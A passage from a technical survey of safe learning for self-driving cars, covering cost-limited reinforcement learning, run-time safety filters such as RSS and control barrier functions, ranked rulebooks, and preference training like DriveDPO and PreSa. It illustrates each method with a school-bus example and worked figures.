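This method can infer a red line from data that contain no violations. If one feature counts illegal passes of school buses and every demonstrator scores zero on it, every mixture also scores zero, so the inferred limit is zero. Comparisons, by contrast, provide no information about an offence that no judge sees. But someone has to include the feature, and the demonstrators have to obey the law. If some of them pass one stopped bus in a hundred, the method treats that rate as safe. It also rules out harmless conduct that nobody demonstrated.

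The driving tests used a simulated four-way intersection and demonstrations generated by a program. In one test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then drove among very aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. When the optimiser found no policy in the safe set, the car stood still before the intersection by default, which was safe but earned no reward.

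The researchers compared CoCoRL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Policies trained on the inferred reward usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered the reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with it. When the researchers added the inferred penalty to the reward for a new task, the policies broke the constraints far more often, probably because the penalty was the wrong size for that reward. Copying the demonstrators worked well in familiar conditions, but it could not handle the new task and became unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

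### A limit set by the rider

Human preferences can also set the limit itself. In the merging study, Li and colleagues combine a rider's attitude to risk, from 0 to 100%, with traffic density to choose a cost limit between 0 and 0.1. The limit is small for a cautious rider in dense traffic and large for an aggressive rider in light traffic. With a risk level of 45% and a traffic density of 0.57 on their scale, the limit is 0.0595.

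The simulated car starts on a ramp and must join the motorway within a 70-metre zone. Twice a second it chooses to speed up, slow down, keep going or change lane. The cost covers collisions, risky situations and pointless moves, such as steering right after a completed merge. Li and colleagues trained the policies in medium traffic and tested each policy over 400 drives at every traffic density. The shield in the table predicts how the car will move after each chosen action and replaces actions that look unsafe or pointless.

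| Version | Cost, dense traffic | Cost, medium traffic | Collision rate, dense traffic | Merging time, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.0% | 11.59 s |
| Cost limit | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.3% | 12.08 s |
| Cost limit and shield | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0% | 12.33 s |
| Cost limit, shield and multi-step value estimates | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 11.87 s |

The cost limit roughly halved the average cost and slowed merging by half a second. But even in medium traffic, where the policy was trained, its cost of 0.13 was above the highest limit a rider could choose. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the limit applies to discounted costs. Most of the remaining reduction in cost came from the shield. The collision rates are weak evidence, since 1.0% of 400 drives is four collisions and 0.3% is about one. PPO, a standard algorithm that Li and colleagues ran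 without a cost limit, had an average cost of 0.01 in dense traffic and 0.03 in medium traffic, about as low as the complete system's.

Of the cost limits tested, 0.01 gave the best cost and the best reward. A limit of 0.001 slowed training, and limits above 0.01 made it unstable. Larger limits brought no benefit, which weakens the case, at least in this simulation, for giving them to riders who prefer aggressive driving. The study reports no test with riders.

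A rider's taste is a reasonable guide to how large a gap in traffic the car should wait for, but a poor guide to how much collision risk is acceptable, because other people bear part of that risk. The same limit covers both here. Engineers who want to let riders adjust the car's style could give red lines such as collisions a separate cost, with a limit riders can't change.

### Simulated highways

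In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared a Lagrangian method with their own system, which checks every step. The system calculates the distance the car needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. In both training and testing, it rejects actions that would leave less than this distance. In the adversarial tests, neighbouring vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane. The table gives the share of test drives without a collision.

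| Scenario | Reward only | Lagrangian method | Check on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0% | 37.9% | 92.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0% | 48.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 64.2% | 92.7% |

The Lagrangian method helped greatly on two lanes but did worse than training on reward alone in three of the six scenarios. It was only a baseline in this study and is sensitive to its settings, so it may do better with careful tuning. Still, the results show that a cost limit in the training objective does not guarantee a safe policy.

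Checking every step gave the best results in all the tests, but the conditions were favourable. The simulator supplied the exact positions of all vehicles, and the car never drove faster than 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The merging and exiting tests had 1,000 drives each, so even a result of no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. When other vehicles cut in, the policy with this check still crashed in 5 to 7% of drives.

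### What an average allows

A limit of 0.01 illegal passes per trip allows 10,000 in a million trips. It also doesn't control where they happen, so a policy could pass every stopped bus on one street and none anywhere else.

A cost limit can be useless in rare situations. If one trip in 100,000 meets a stopped bus, a policy that passes every stopped bus has a cost of 0.00001, a thousandth of the limit. The penalty for a violation stays at zero, and the policy never learns to wait. Engineers can avoid this by setting the limit per stopped bus instead of per trip and by training on scenes where stopped buses are common. As with preferences, they must first know that stopped buses matter.

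The limit applies only to the finished policy. In the highway study, about 10% of the Lagrangian method's training drives on two lanes ended in a collision, as did 81% of those at exits. These collisions do no harm in simulation but would rule out such training on public roads. Testers must then confirm that the finished policy meets its limit. To be 95% sure that a policy makes fewer than 0.01 illegal passes per trip, they need about 300 trips without one. For a limit of one illegal pass per million trips, they need about three million trips without one.

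### Zero limits and limits on every step

Setting the cost limit to zero removes the allowance for violations. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. In theory, a zero limit is therefore as strict as a hard constraint.

A cost limit of zero (*d* = 0) is difficult to reach in training. With this limit, the penalty weight rises after every violation and never comes down. An early run of violations can leave it so high that the policy becomes overcautious, a problem that Wagner and colleagues describe with large penalties. Many policies also choose actions at random with some small probability, so their cost approaches zero without reaching it. If some violations are unavoidable, such as collisions that other drivers cause, no policy meets the limit and the weight rises throughout training. The cost therefore has to count only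 violations that the car could have prevented.

A limit on every step prevents the policy from offsetting a violation at one moment with good conduct at another. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) imposes such limits on each planned trajectory. Some are fixed: a top speed of 13.9 metres per second, a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and a gap of at least 10 metres to the vehicle ahead. Another comes from drone recordings of real traffic. A model gives each small movement a cost, which is low if human drivers often move that way, and the planner rejects any plan that includes a step with a cost above 0.05.

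The plans succeeded 86% of the time. They never broke the learned limit, which is expected because the planner enforced the same limit used in the test. A limit learned this way permits common behaviour, including common offences, and may forbid a rare but necessary swerve.

Limits on single steps must also account for later steps. A car at 13.9 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 19 metres to stop. At 15 metres from a stopped school bus, it might still satisfy every limit on speed, acceleration and distance, but it can no longer stop in time to avoid passing the bus illegally. The constraint has to slow the car while it still has room to stop, so the car must recognise the bus's flashing lights from more than 19 metres away.

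## Rules checked while the car drives

A run-time filter is software in the moving car that checks each plan before the car carries it out. The shield in Li and colleagues' merging study and the distance check in Yan and colleagues' highway study both work this way. A filter repeats three steps, usually several times a second:

1. The policy proposes a plan for the next few seconds.
2. A checker predicts where the plan would take the car and where other road users might go, and tests the result against each rule.
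3. If the plan passes, the car carries it out unchanged. If it fails, the filter substitutes the nearest plan that passes, or a fallback such as braking to a stop.

Suppose the policy plans to creep past the stopped school bus at 2 metres per second. The checker finds that the plan crosses a line just behind the bus while the lights are flashing, so the filter replaces it with one that stops before the line. The reward for creeping past does not affect this check.

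### A formula for a safe gap

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a filter can check. The three researchers, who work at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, argue that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough. They want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours in the United States. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

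RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't take the right of way unless others give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For a car that follows another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{gentle}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{hard}}}\right]_+$$

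The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub> | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *v*<sub>f</sub> | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a*<sub>accel</sub> | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>gentle</sub> | Gentlest braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
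| *b*<sub>hard</sub> | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres during its response time and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21² / 8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 65.4 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. A response time of 1.5 seconds would raise the minimum gap to 73 metres. With the original response time, the minimum would be 13 metres if the rear car could always brake at 8 metres per second squared.

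When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, during which it must not accelerate harder than *a*<sub>accel</sub>. It must then brake at *b*<sub>gentle</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is still too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which follows these instructions never hits the car in front. The proof starts at a moment when the gap is safe. No collision can happen before the gap becomes too short, and at that moment the rear car still has exactly enough room to stop. Either the gap recovers or the car stops and later sets off with a safe gap. The same argument then applies again, so the result holds for a drive of any length. The calculation also takes little computation, because the car can work out an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately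 and obey the strictest.

For cars that approach each other in the same lane, the formula adds the two stopping distances. If both drive at 20 metres per second and brake at 4 metres per second squared, they need a gap of about 131 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety theorems for both directions.

Behind a stationary bus, *v*<sub>f</sub> is zero. With the same response time and braking, a car at 13.9 metres per second needs 35 metres to stop. The earlier figure of 19 metres assumed harder braking and an instant response. The 35-metre gap only prevents the car from hitting the bus. None of the five rules forbids driving around a stopped bus, although the rule about limited visibility should make the car allow for a child hidden in front of the bus. An engineer has to add the school-bus rule separately, for example by treating a line behind the bus as a stationary obstacle.

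### Barrier functions and reachability

A control barrier function is another way to keep a car out of forbidden states. It is a function *h* of the car's state that is zero or positive wherever the car is safe. The filter then requires

$$\dot h\;\ge\;-k\,h$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and *k* is a positive constant. The closer the car is to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach that edge.

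For the school bus, *h* can be the car's distance *d* from the line behind the bus. That distance shrinks at the car's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *kd*. With *k* = 0.3 per second, the car may drive at up to 12 metres per second when it is 40 metres from the line and up to 3 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. At 10 metres, the filter leaves a policy output of 2 metres per second unchanged but reduces an output of 5 to 3, the nearest permitted speed.

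Sometimes the car has no permitted action. If it is driving at 12 metres per second and first detects the flashing lights 20 metres from the line, it has to slow to 6 metres per second immediately, which its brakes can't do.

In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) acknowledge a similar problem where a road narrows abruptly. They tested a filter meant to keep the car from hitting road edges, using a deliberately undertrained policy in four simulated road layouts. Without the filter, the car hit the edges an average of 7.0 to 28.6 times per 30-second run, depending on the layout. With it, the car never hit them in 20 runs. However, the simulated car was 16 centimetres long and could brake at 40 metres per second squared, ten times the gentle braking in the RSS example. The filter also ignored other vehicles.

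A reachability check works out which states the car could still reach, and whether it could still escape danger if other road users behaved in the worst possible way. *ConDR* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, tested on simulated aircraft and drones. The filter gives each state a safety value, and when the value falls to zero, it replaces the ordinary controller's action with the safest one available. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports a similar test with an F1TENTH car, a small racing vehicle. Without a filter, the car crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it averaged 187 metres without a crash. Every run began in a state the method had already verified as safe.

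### Driving with and without a filter

In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) added a barrier function to a learned planner and tested it on nuPlan, the simulated traffic benchmark used in the Gen-Drive study. The planner starts with a random path and refines it in steps. After each step, the filter predicts how the car would actually follow the path and lowers its speed where it would come too close to another vehicle. The filter doesn't change the steering, so the car stays on its planned path.

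Without a filter, the planner had collided in 68 scenes, about 7% of a standard test set. The researchers ran several versions on all 68. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Version | Scenes with a collision | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.00 |
| Planner nudged away from other vehicles, without a constraint | 74% | 0.15 |
| Earlier barrier method that can also change the steering | 79% | 0.10 |
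| New filter, applied only to the finished plan | 17% | 0.47 |
| New filter, applied at every refinement step | 10% | 0.59 |

The filter prevented most of the collisions. Ku and Lyu chose scenes in which the original planner had failed, so its 100% failure rate there simply reflects that choice, but the filter also raised the score on the whole test set from 0.83 to 0.88. In one illustrated scene, the earlier barrier method avoided a collision by swerving into the oncoming lane, while the new filter made the car give way and then turn.

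The improvement requires more computing time. Filtering at every step takes five times as long as running the planner alone, which leaves two plans per second. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 10 metres between plans. Checking only the finished plan takes 1.5 times as long as running the planner alone.

The remaining 10% shows how a filter with a mathematical proof can still fail. The proof holds only if the car can keep its distance by stopping, but another vehicle can drive into a stationary car. Ku and Lyu attribute most of the remaining collisions to simulated vehicles that sometimes close in from all sides. The constraint also isn't strictly hard, because their program includes slack that lets a plan violate it somewhat when the plan can't satisfy it.

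In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) compared a run-time correction with retraining. Their system leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a gate. When the gate estimates that the policy is heading into danger but can still recover, it applies a learned correction until the danger has passed. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 nuPlan scenes.

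| Version | Unsafe scenes repaired | Safe scenes that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and correction | 117 of 244 | 1,451 of 1,464 |
| Whole policy retrained by reinforcement learning | 45.5% of 244 | 871 of 1,464 |

The total number of unsafe scenes fell from 244 to 140 with the gate but rose to about 726 with retraining. Both versions trained on the same unsafe scenes. In scenes where the original policy was safe, the gate was open only 1.2% of the time. This is good evidence for correcting a policy selectively, though other ways of retraining might do less damage. The gate left more than half of the unsafe scenes unfixed.

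*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that refines a learned planner's output. When the researchers removed only the layer's geometric feasibility test, collisions over 36 simulated routes rose from 10 to 17, although the car drove almost the same distance.

### When two rules conflict

In one of Guan and Li's scenes, the car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle came in from the side. The original policy braked harder and crashed. With the gate, the car sped up and got past. Their definition of an unsafe scene covers collisions and leaving the drivable area but not red lights, so the gate's rules didn't conflict. A filter that enforces both collision avoidance and red lights needs to specify which takes priority.

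*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy for ranking the rules. Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds the car spends above the limit. If it only recorded whether the car had exceeded the limit, a car that was already speeding would get the same score whether or not it slowed down.

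When the rules are fully ranked, a program compares two plans on the highest rule first. The plan that breaks that rule less wins, however badly it does on the others. If the two plans tie, the program moves to the next rule.

Suppose a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and a solid line separates it from the next lane. Censi and colleagues analyse a similar case with these plans, where 1 marks a violation:

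| Plan | Remains blocked | Crosses the line | Comes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rulebooks rank getting past the obstacle highest. If keeping a safe distance ranks second, the car crosses the lane line to pass, but if staying in the lane ranks second, it stays in the lane and passes closer to the obstacle. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, swapping these two rules changed the path in the same way. A rulebook can also leave the two rules unranked, and developers can then choose either plan.

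If the obstacle is a stopped school bus, both rankings make the car pass it. To make the car wait, the engineer has to add the school-bus rule and rank it above getting past obstacles.

### Ranking and adding penalties

Weighted penalties can lead to a different decision than ranked rules. With the earlier penalty of 30 points and one point per second of delay, the car passes the bus illegally instead of waiting 40 seconds. If the school-bus rule ranks above delay, the car waits, even if the delay is an hour.

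A very large weight could imitate this ranking. If no delay exceeds 3,600 seconds, a penalty of 3,601 points is enough. Each additional level needs a weight larger than the maximum combined penalty from the levels below it. If the middle rule could also reach 3,600 units of violation, the top weight would have to be about 13 million. In training, penalties of this size reintroduce the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described in 2016. A planner that compares finished plans rule by rule avoids this problem.

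A drawback of ranking is that the smallest improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the lower ones. If the clearance rule always rewarded more distance, the car would cross several lanes to gain a few centimetres. Censi and colleagues avoid this in their tests by counting a violation only when the car is closer than a set distance. They also allow weighted sums, but only among rules of equal rank, such as those against late lane changes before a junction and against sharp turns.

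In an example about liability from Censi and colleagues, the order of priority among the rules changes what the car does. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and a collision is unavoidable. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits a vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities concerning safety and liability.

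Rankings can also guide training. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, rank safety above reaching the target, and the target above comfort. They multiply the score for each requirement by the scores of all those ranked above it, so comfort adds no reward while the car is unsafe. They prove that the additional reward doesn't change which policy is best for the original task reward. The additional reward helps the policy learn, but it doesn't enforce any requirement in the finished car.

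### What a guarantee depends on

A hard constraint rules out every violation, but only if a permitted plan always exists. With ranked rules, the car can always choose a plan, even when every option is bad, but the only guarantee is that it chooses the least serious violation among the plans it considers.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the car perceives the scene correctly, including the bus's flashing lights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should detect every object. If their failures were independent and each missed a given danger about once in 30,000 hours, both would miss it at the same time about once in a billion hours. But another vehicle that hides the bus could make both fail at once. Radar also can't serve as a second check on the flashing lights, because it doesn't detect their colour.

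The rule must also be measurable. For the Texas school-bus law, a program can measure fairly directly whether the bus has moved or its lights have gone out, but it has to recognise the bus driver's wave as a signal. It also needs a map or another way to tell whether the bus is on a separate roadway.

Finally, the calculations assume limits on what other drivers and the car itself will do. If the front car in the RSS example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs 45 metres and may crash if the gap is only 40. If worn brakes limit the rear car to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 59 metres. No rule for one car can prevent every collision. On a busy motorway, a car with vehicles on all sides can't stop one of them from hitting it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that a car following RSS won't cause an accident.

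### Objections and replies

One objection is that filters make cars too cautious. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would raise the gap in the example from 40 to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow, and want regulators to set reasonable values. Ku and Lyu point out that emergency braking, a common fallback, can itself be dangerous in dense traffic.

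Engineers can reduce unnecessary interventions. When Ku and Lyu applied their constraint only to vehicles that might come close, the score on the 68 difficult scenes rose from 0.47 to 0.59, and collisions did not increase. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) reports about 50% less intervention effort than a standard barrier filter in 100 collision-avoidance tests. The method estimates how much correction an action will require later, while keeping the original safety condition.

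Other solutions make the safety check depend partly on the learned system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that can use lane information from the learned layer. In simulated tests with false obstacles, it identified some of them as outside the car's lane and eased off the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter less strict when the policy is confident. Early tests with small racing cars went well, but a policy can be confident and still wrong, for instance when it encounters a school bus.

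Another objection is that nobody can list every case in advance. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's software and estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. General rules help, because a rule against collisions covers a falling scooter even if nobody listed that case. The filter also needs only the few rules that the car must never break, since the policy can learn good driving from demonstrations or preferences. However, the filter can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down.

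The law also contains terms that no sensor can measure. Drivers owe others a duty of "reasonable care", and courts decide case by case what that means. RSS replaces the phrase with distances and braking rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present this as one interpretation of the law, so their proof shows that a car follows their interpretation, but a court could still find that it drove carelessly. The school-bus rule is much easier to write as a formula than a duty to drive carefully near children who have just got off the bus, because most of the rule's conditions are visible events.

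## Combining preferences with rules and cost limits

Written rules can't capture everything that makes driving careful, and people's comparisons of plans may miss rare offences, so researchers have tried to combine preferences with rules or safety labels. Some use a program that applies rules to decide which of two plans is better. Others train on people's comparisons under a separate safety constraint, or let people choose only among plans that obey the rules.

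### Scoring plans by rule

NAVSIM's PDM score is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a planner that uses the same formula to choose among its own plans. The score multiplies its factors for at-fault collisions (*NC*) and drivable-area compliance (*DAC*) by an average of the other ratings.

*MORE* (2026) describes how the benchmark measures each term. Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to a safe maximum that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed estimates. The time-to-collision test checks that no collision is imminent, assuming constant speed and heading. Comfort requires acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to stay within set bounds. Collisions with static objects carry a smaller penalty.

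Suppose the road bends and the policy proposes two trajectories. One follows the bend, and the other cuts the corner across the pavement.

| | Follows the bend | Cuts the corner |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (*NC*) | 1 | 1 |
| Drivable area (*DAC*) | 1 | 0 |
| Time to collision | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Comfort | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average of the last three | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| PDM score | 0.83 | 0 |

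On the average alone, the trajectory that cuts the corner would win. Its *DAC* of zero cancels that advantage.

The test covers only four seconds. According to *S2Planner* (2026), other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting to the car, and the planner cannot revise its plan. The score therefore measures whether a plan would have been safe among those recorded movements, not how the policy performs when others respond to it.

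### DriveDPO

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM scores to build comparisons, in order to correct a weakness of copying human drivers. If a driver brakes behind another car, a policy that copies the driver gets the same penalty for stopping two metres too early as for two metres too late, although only the late stop might cause a crash.

Their policy chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories, which the researchers obtained by clustering recorded human drives. In the first stage of training, a program gives each trajectory *a* a target probability proportional to

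$$\text{Sim}(a)^{0.1}\cdot\text{PDMS}(a)$$

Sim measures how close the trajectory is to the one the human driver took, and PDMS is its PDM score. A trajectory with a PDM score of zero has a target of zero, even if it closely matches the human driver's. If two trajectories have equal PDM scores, one with a thousand times the Sim value gets only about twice the probability. The network learns to approximate these targets, so it can still assign some probability to unsafe trajectories.

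The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each scene, the program draws 1,024 candidate trajectories from the current policy and chooses the one with the highest target probability. Among those with a PDM score below 0.3, it rejects the one closest to the human path. Most candidates scoring that low collide or leave the road. Under the PDM formula, the others must both fail the time-to-collision test and make poor progress. The rejected trajectory therefore resembles human driving but is unsafe, such as a stop that comes slightly too late.

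The table gives the results on NAVSIM, out of 100. The last row is the recorded human driver.

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

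The policy trained on the rules alone stayed on the road far more often than the one trained by imitation, but it lost about twice as many points for collisions. Shang and colleagues attribute the collisions to aggressive driving by a policy that doesn't account for what human drivers intend. The policy lost these points even though it was trained on the same score used to evaluate it. Human driving evidently contained useful information about safety that the policy didn't learn from the rules.

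DPO added 1.2 points, but only 0.5 when the researchers paired the best candidate with the one that had the lowest target probability. More than half of the improvement therefore came from choosing rejected examples that resemble human driving.

The remaining faults are too frequent for limits that should never be crossed. The test set has about 12,000 scenes, so a collision score of 98.5 means at-fault collisions in at least 180 of them, and a drivable-area score of 98.1 means the car left the road in about 230. The faults also tend to occur in the same scenes. If faults were independent across categories, applying the formula to the average scores would give about the reported 90.0, but it gives 88.2. *S2Planner* warns against reconstructing the overall score from averages in this way.

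Shang and colleagues also trained and tested their method on Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark in which the policy's actions affect what happens next. The policy reached the destination in time and without a traffic violation on 30.6% of the 220 routes, compared with 30.0% for the best earlier method they list.

A program generated the preferences from recorded human drives and the scores, without any person comparing the pairs. Mistakes in the scoring rules therefore carry over into the preferences. Suppose there is room to pass a stopped school bus, and PDM-Closed's estimate of safe progress assumes that the car will pass. A trajectory that waits makes no progress and scores 0.58, while one that creeps past with a progress score of 0.5 gets 0.79. The program would prefer the illegal pass, and DPO would train the policy to do the same. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the PDM score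 can't capture every risk and that the rules and the simulator limit the quality of the labels.

An engineer could add a multiplier for school buses, as the benchmark's second version did for traffic lights and for driving direction. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives that version's formula, which also adds lane keeping and another comfort measure to the average. However, the second version waives violations that the human driver committed, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains. The school bus multiplier would therefore have no effect if the recorded driver passed the bus illegally.

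### Ranking several wrong actions

A single pair can't show how much worse one violation is than another. In a 2026 study from Tokyo, Li, Thompson and colleagues, in *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization*, train on longer rankings. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For three options the probability of a ranking is

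$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

Suppose waiting behind the school bus scores 2.0, creeping past scores 0.5 and passing at speed scores −1.0. The probability of ranking them in that order is 0.79 × 0.82, or about 64%. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that with only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

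Li and colleagues built 51,124 rankings from drives in the CARLA simulator. The best action in each ranking came from the simulator's expert driver. A program altered that action to make two or three worse ones, which steered wrongly in turns, sped up or braked inappropriately, or ignored lights and pedestrians. The researchers gave each worse action one of four risk levels. For example, slowing for a red light without stopping is a medium risk, and driving through it at full speed is a critical one. Here, too, the preferences come from rules instead of human comparisons.

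The study also addresses a side effect of DPO called probability collapse. DPO rewards the policy for making the chosen action more likely relative to the rejected one, which it can do while both become less likely. Suppose a policy at a red light behaves like this:

| Action | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Roll through | 0.30 | 0.03 |
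| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Stopping was twice as likely as rolling through and is now ten times as likely, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.45 at β = 0.35. But the car stops only half as often as before, because most of the probability has moved to actions that nobody compared.

To counter this, Li and colleagues add the term −λ log π(chosen action) to the loss, which grows as the expert's action becomes less likely. With their λ of 0.1, the change in the example raises this term by 0.07 but lowers the DPO loss by 0.24, so the total loss still falls. The term penalizes making stopping less likely, but it doesn't set a minimum probability for it.

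They tested the policies on 12 simulated routes, five times each. An infraction score of 1 would mean no violations.

| Training | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 53.74 | 63.0% | 0.869 |
| DPO on pairs | 55.63 | 63.5% | 0.880 |
| Rankings | 55.87 | 64.0% | 0.880 |
| Rankings, larger β in dangerous scenes | 56.42 | 64.3% | 0.887 |
| The same with the added term | 58.26 | 65.9% | 0.891 |

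Rankings worked only slightly better than pairs, and the infraction score stayed the same. The largest gain over DPO came with the added term. Li and colleagues report the same driving score of 58.26 for a version with the added term and a fixed β, so it is unclear whether changing β by scene helped. A larger weight on the term was harmful, and at λ = 1 the policy drove about as well as one that only copied the expert. The single infraction score doesn't show how many red lights the cars ran.

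### Human comparisons under a safety constraint

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, separates what people like from what they consider safe. As Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) describe it in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, people compare answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harm, and label each answer safe or unsafe. Developers fit a reward model and a cost model to these judgments, then use reinforcement learning to seek a policy with a high learned reward and a learned cost under a set limit.

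Gong and colleagues doubt that this works well for control tasks such as driving. A language model's answer can count as one decision, but a car makes hundreds in a row, and small errors in the learned models add up. At ten decisions per second, a 20-second drive contains 200 decisions. A cost model that underestimates the cost by 0.005 at every step would underestimate the drive's total cost by 1, enough to offset the cost of an illegal pass.

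The paper's own method, PreSa, trains neither model. It needs feedback on which recorded clip in each pair does the task better and whether each clip is safe. A judge can therefore prefer one clip and still label both unsafe.

PreSa gives each clip τ a score that depends on how much more likely its actions have become under the new policy than under the original one:

$$\psi(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

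It compares this score with *z*, the average score of all the clips. The difference gives the probability that the policy "predicts" the clip's safety label *y*, which is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe:

$$p(y\mid\tau)=\sigma\big(y\,(\psi(\tau)-z)\big)$$

If a clip of a car creeping past the school bus scores 3 below average, the probability of its "unsafe" label is 0.95. If it scores 1 above average, the probability is only 0.27, and training has to make the clip's actions less likely. The full objective combines this with a DPO-style loss for the comparisons:

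$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\nu\ge0}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\pi)+\nu\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid\tau)]\big)$$

The multiplier ν works as in the Lagrangian method, rising while the average probability of the correct labels is below the threshold δ.

Gong and colleagues define the permitted policies as those that reach δ on every clip, but their training objective only requires the average to reach δ. With δ = 0.95, a policy could get 0.96 on 99% of the clips and zero on the remaining 1%, and its average would still be 0.9504. If the clips of stopped school buses made up that 1%, a policy that had learned the opposite of the rule would still meet the training requirement.

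They also prove that, with enough clips, the average on the training data is close to the average on new clips from the same source. But the tuned policy may drive into situations that the recordings don't cover, and the proof doesn't bound how often the policy breaks a rule there.

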